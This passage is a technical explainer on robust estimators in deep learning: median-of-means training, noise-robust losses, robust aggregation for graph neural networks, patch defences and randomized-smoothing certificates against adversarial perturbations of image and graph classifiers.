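
### Taking the median over blocks

*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) keeps the usual losses but changes how training averages them. At each step, it splits a batch of examples into blocks and, for each block, computes the average difference in loss between two competing sets of weights. It then updates the weights using only the block whose average is the median. A few bad examples can distort the averages of a few blocks without changing the median much.

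The blocks have to be small if there are many bad examples. When a quarter of the examples are bad, a random block of two is entirely clean 56% of the time, but a block of three only 42%.

In one simulation with a quarter of the outcomes badly wrong, DeepMoM's error was 2.5 times its error on clean data. Huber's loss had an error 69 times that clean-data baseline, and least squares 122 times. Huang and Lederer picked the number of blocks that gave the lowest test error, which favours their method, though they chose Huber's threshold the same way. For classifying seven types of cancer from 1,881 molecular measurements per sample, they used cross-validation. DeepMoM classified 91.5% of samples correctly, compared with 78.1% for a network with the usual loss.

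Huang and Lederer also corrupted some training inputs by adding random noise about 30 times as large as a typical input value. This noise is far larger than an imperceptible perturbation, and they leave adversarial attacks to future work.

### Wrong labels, and a test with adversarial images

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network gives to the training label. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) replaces it with a family of losses that multiply the label's influence on the weights by a power of p. In one of the better settings, the power is 0.81, so a label that the network gives 90% probability keeps 92% of its influence, and a label with 1% probability keeps 2.4%. Once a network has learned the general pattern from the correct labels, it gives most wrong labels a low probability, so they lose most of their influence. Unusual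 images with correct labels also lose some influence.

Jana and Ghosh randomly changed some of the training labels in Fashion-MNIST and tested the networks on clean images:

| Wrong training labels | Cross-entropy | rSDNet, same setting | Generalised cross-entropy, a 2018 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 80.2% | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 84.4% | 83.4% |

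So limiting the pull of unlikely labels helps a great deal, though rSDNet has little advantage here over the older loss.

Jana and Ghosh also say that rSDNet improves robustness to adversarial attacks, but their evidence for this is weak. The influence function in their theory concerns unusual training inputs, not altered inputs to a trained network, and they say that a full analysis of adversarial robustness has yet to be developed.

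The experiment used adversarial MNIST digits computed on a separate small network, so the attack was never aimed at the classifier under test. Each classifier was trained entirely on such digits and tested on others from the same source. With a one-step attack, the network trained with plain cross-entropy classified 97.76% of the altered test digits correctly, compared with 97.79% for the best of 30 rSDNet settings. With a multi-step attack, the figures were 99.49% and 99.58%.

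These accuracies are suspiciously high. The same kind of network, trained and tested on ordinary digits, scores only 98.2%. The multi-step attack normally uses the correct label to compute each change, so the networks probably learned to read the label from the change. After this training, the cross-entropy network classified only 65% of unaltered digits correctly. For another of the four attacks, every method's accuracy on altered and unaltered digits agrees to four decimal places, which suggests that the attack hardly changed the images. The experiment shows that rSDNet can learn from altered images about as well as cross-entropy does, but not that either network can withstand an attack.

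These losses could still make a network harder to fool by keeping it from fitting wrong labels that create adversarial examples nearby. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit by attacking the trained network. It would probably be small for ordinary photograph classifiers, which are fragile even when trained on clean labels.

### When the attacker controls a few parts of one input

Robust estimators are more directly useful when an attacker can change a few parts of an input by any amount. The parts then form a sample, most of it clean. Suppose a classifier collects evidence from five parts of an image, and a positive total means "cat":

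| What the attacker does | Evidence from the five parts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Changes one part | −20, 2, 2, 1, 1 | −2.8 | 1 |
| Changes two parts | −20, −20, 2, 1, 1 | −7.2 | 1 |
| Changes three parts | −20, −20, −20, 1, 1 | −11.6 | −20 |
| Lowers every part by 2.1 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −1.1, −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

A single corrupted part can change the sign of the mean, but changing the sign of the median takes three, which matches its breakdown point of 3/5. With fewer than three corrupted parts, the median is only guaranteed to stay within the range of the clean values, and this may not be enough to keep the right label. If one of the clean parts had given −1 instead of 1, two corrupted parts could have lowered the median to −1.

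Graph neural networks fit this description well. They classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and each layer combines a node's features with those of its neighbours, usually by a weighted mean or a sum. An attacker who adds false links adds values to the sample being combined. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021), Liang Chen and colleagues attributed the success of such attacks to the weighted mean's low breakdown point, and found that using a median or a trimmed mean instead made the networks considerably more robust.

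Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, looked for an estimator that is also smooth, so that the usual training methods work. Their starting point was the medoid, the data point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Their "soft medoid" is a weighted average in which point xᵢ has a weight proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ / T),

where Dᵢ is its total distance to the other points and T is a setting called the temperature. A very high temperature gives the mean, and a temperature near zero gives the medoid. For the values −20, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the total distance is 86 for the corrupted value and 23 or 24 for the others. With T = 10, the corrupted value gets only 0.05% of the weight, and the soft medoid is 1.46. The average of the four clean values is 1.5.

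Geisler and colleagues proved that the soft medoid, at any finite temperature, has the same breakdown point as the median. As long as clean points outnumber bad ones, moving the bad ones further away shrinks their weight exponentially, which is faster than their distance grows. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves the same result for a related estimator, the soft median.

For a node with four clean values, counting its own, the guarantee covers up to three false links of equal weight. Geisler and colleagues reported that the soft medoid improved robustness to changed links by a factor of 3 on one citation dataset and 5.5 on another. They also pointed out that a false link can't add an arbitrarily distant value, because it has to lead to a node in the graph. The breakdown point therefore describes an attack more extreme than the real one, and we can learn little from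 it about false neighbours that are only moderately unusual.

Later tests suggest that this gap matters. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) re-examined seven popular defences, including one based on the soft median. Earlier evaluations had mostly used attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Against adapted attacks, most of the defences did no better than an undefended network, or only slightly better. This is consistent with the breakdown theorems, which limit how far an attacker can distort one averaging step but don't guarantee that the final label is correct.

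### Patches on images

A sticker on a road sign is a similar problem, since the attacker completely controls a small patch of the image and nothing outside it. But taking a median at the top of an ordinary deep network wouldn't help much. Each layer combines neighbouring parts of the previous one, so after many layers nearly every feature depends on most of the image, and one patch can corrupt nearly all of them. Stacking layers therefore makes the network more vulnerable to patches, because it mixes parts of the image rather than because it amplifies errors.

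*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by using networks whose features each depend on only a small window of the image. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and the windows are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, with 26 in each direction. A patch 32 pixels wide can then touch at most 6 windows in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in total, which leaves about 95% of the features unaffected.

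PatchGuard then looks for a region with suspiciously strong evidence for a class and masks it before adding up the rest, much as a trimmed mean drops extreme values. For many images, it can prove that no patch of a given size, anywhere in the image, changes the label. Unlike the graph defences in the re-evaluation, it guarantees the final answer in these cases, so a better-designed patch of the same size can't change it. Accuracy on ordinary images is lower because no window contains the whole object.

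### When every part changes a little

In the last row of the five-part table, the attacker lowers every part by 2.1, so the mean and the median both fall by 2.1 and change sign. An outlier-resistant estimator has no outlier to reject, just as when every value in the training data has shifted. The same is true of the usual adversarial photographs.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got round this by having the defender create a sample. Their method makes many copies of the input, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the label the network gives most often. Every copy still contains the attacker's change, but the noise is so much larger that the change can only slightly alter how often each label appears.

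To see how much, take any set of possible inputs, such as all those the network calls a cat, and let q be the probability that a noisy copy falls in it. The attacker shifts the input by δ, a change of l2 length r. Compared with the original noisy copies, the shifted ones become steadily more common in the direction of δ and rarer in the opposite direction. The set that loses the most probability is therefore everything on the rear side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that direction the noise is a single normal variable, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(q) ahead of the original input, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. After the shift, it lies only σΦ⁻¹(q) − r ahead, and the probability has dropped to

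Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).

No other set with the same q can lose more, so the label "cat" keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(q). If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues proved that 49% of test images were classified correctly under every change with an l2 size below 0.5. For a 224 × 224 photograph, this is an RMS change of about a third of a brightness step. The noise has an l2 size of almost 200 when σ is 0.5. The network has to recognise very noisy photographs to guarantee correct answers under a tiny change, which is why people train it on noisy images first. Training on noise did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' network, but they didn't take a vote over noisy copies when using it.

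### Why regression needs the median

When a network predicts a number, there are no votes to count across the noisy copies. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) takes the median of the outputs rather than the more obvious average. The paper deals with object detectors, which predict the coordinates of a box around each object.

Suppose a detector puts the left edge of a box at pixel 43 on 99% of the noisy copies and at pixel 1,000 on the other 1%. The mean is about 53. An attacker with a budget of half of σ can raise the share of wild outputs from 1% to as much as

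Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) + 0.5) = 3.4%,

which moves the mean to about 75. The median stays at 43. If the outputs had no upper limit, there would be no limit on how far the mean could move either, since a very rare output could be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee for the median follows from the formula for classification. Let y be a value such that the output is at most y on a share q of the noisy copies. After an attack of size r, the output is still at most y on a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ). This is one half when q = Φ(r/σ), so the new median can't be higher than the value that used to have a share Φ(r/σ) of the outputs below it. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit, and together

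old Φ(−r/σ) percentile ≤ new median ≤ old Φ(r/σ) percentile.

With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.125, r/σ is 0.5, and the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If those percentiles of the detector's outputs are pixels 40 and 46, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that range. The defender has to estimate the percentiles from a limited number of copies, and so has to widen the limits to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 copies and 99% confidence, the upper limit would be about the 726th smallest output instead of the 692nd.

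The guarantee holds for any network, even one without a bounded Lipschitz constant. But it only limits how far an attack can move the median. If the detector's outputs vary widely under noise, the limits will be far apart, and the median may be wrong even without an attack.

The added noise also connects this problem to contamination. Without noise, changing every image slightly counts as replacing all the data. With noise, the distributions of the original and attacked copies overlap, and their total-variation distance is only

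2Φ(r/2σ) − 1.

For a budget of half of σ, this share is 20%. Although the attacker has changed every pixel of every copy, the effect on the network's outputs is no worse than replacing a fifth of those outputs, which a median can tolerate. The equivalent share reaches one half when r is about 1.35σ. At that point, a general argument about contamination would no longer give any limit. The percentile formula still does because it uses the exact shape of the noise, but its limits are as wide as the 9th and 91st percentiles.
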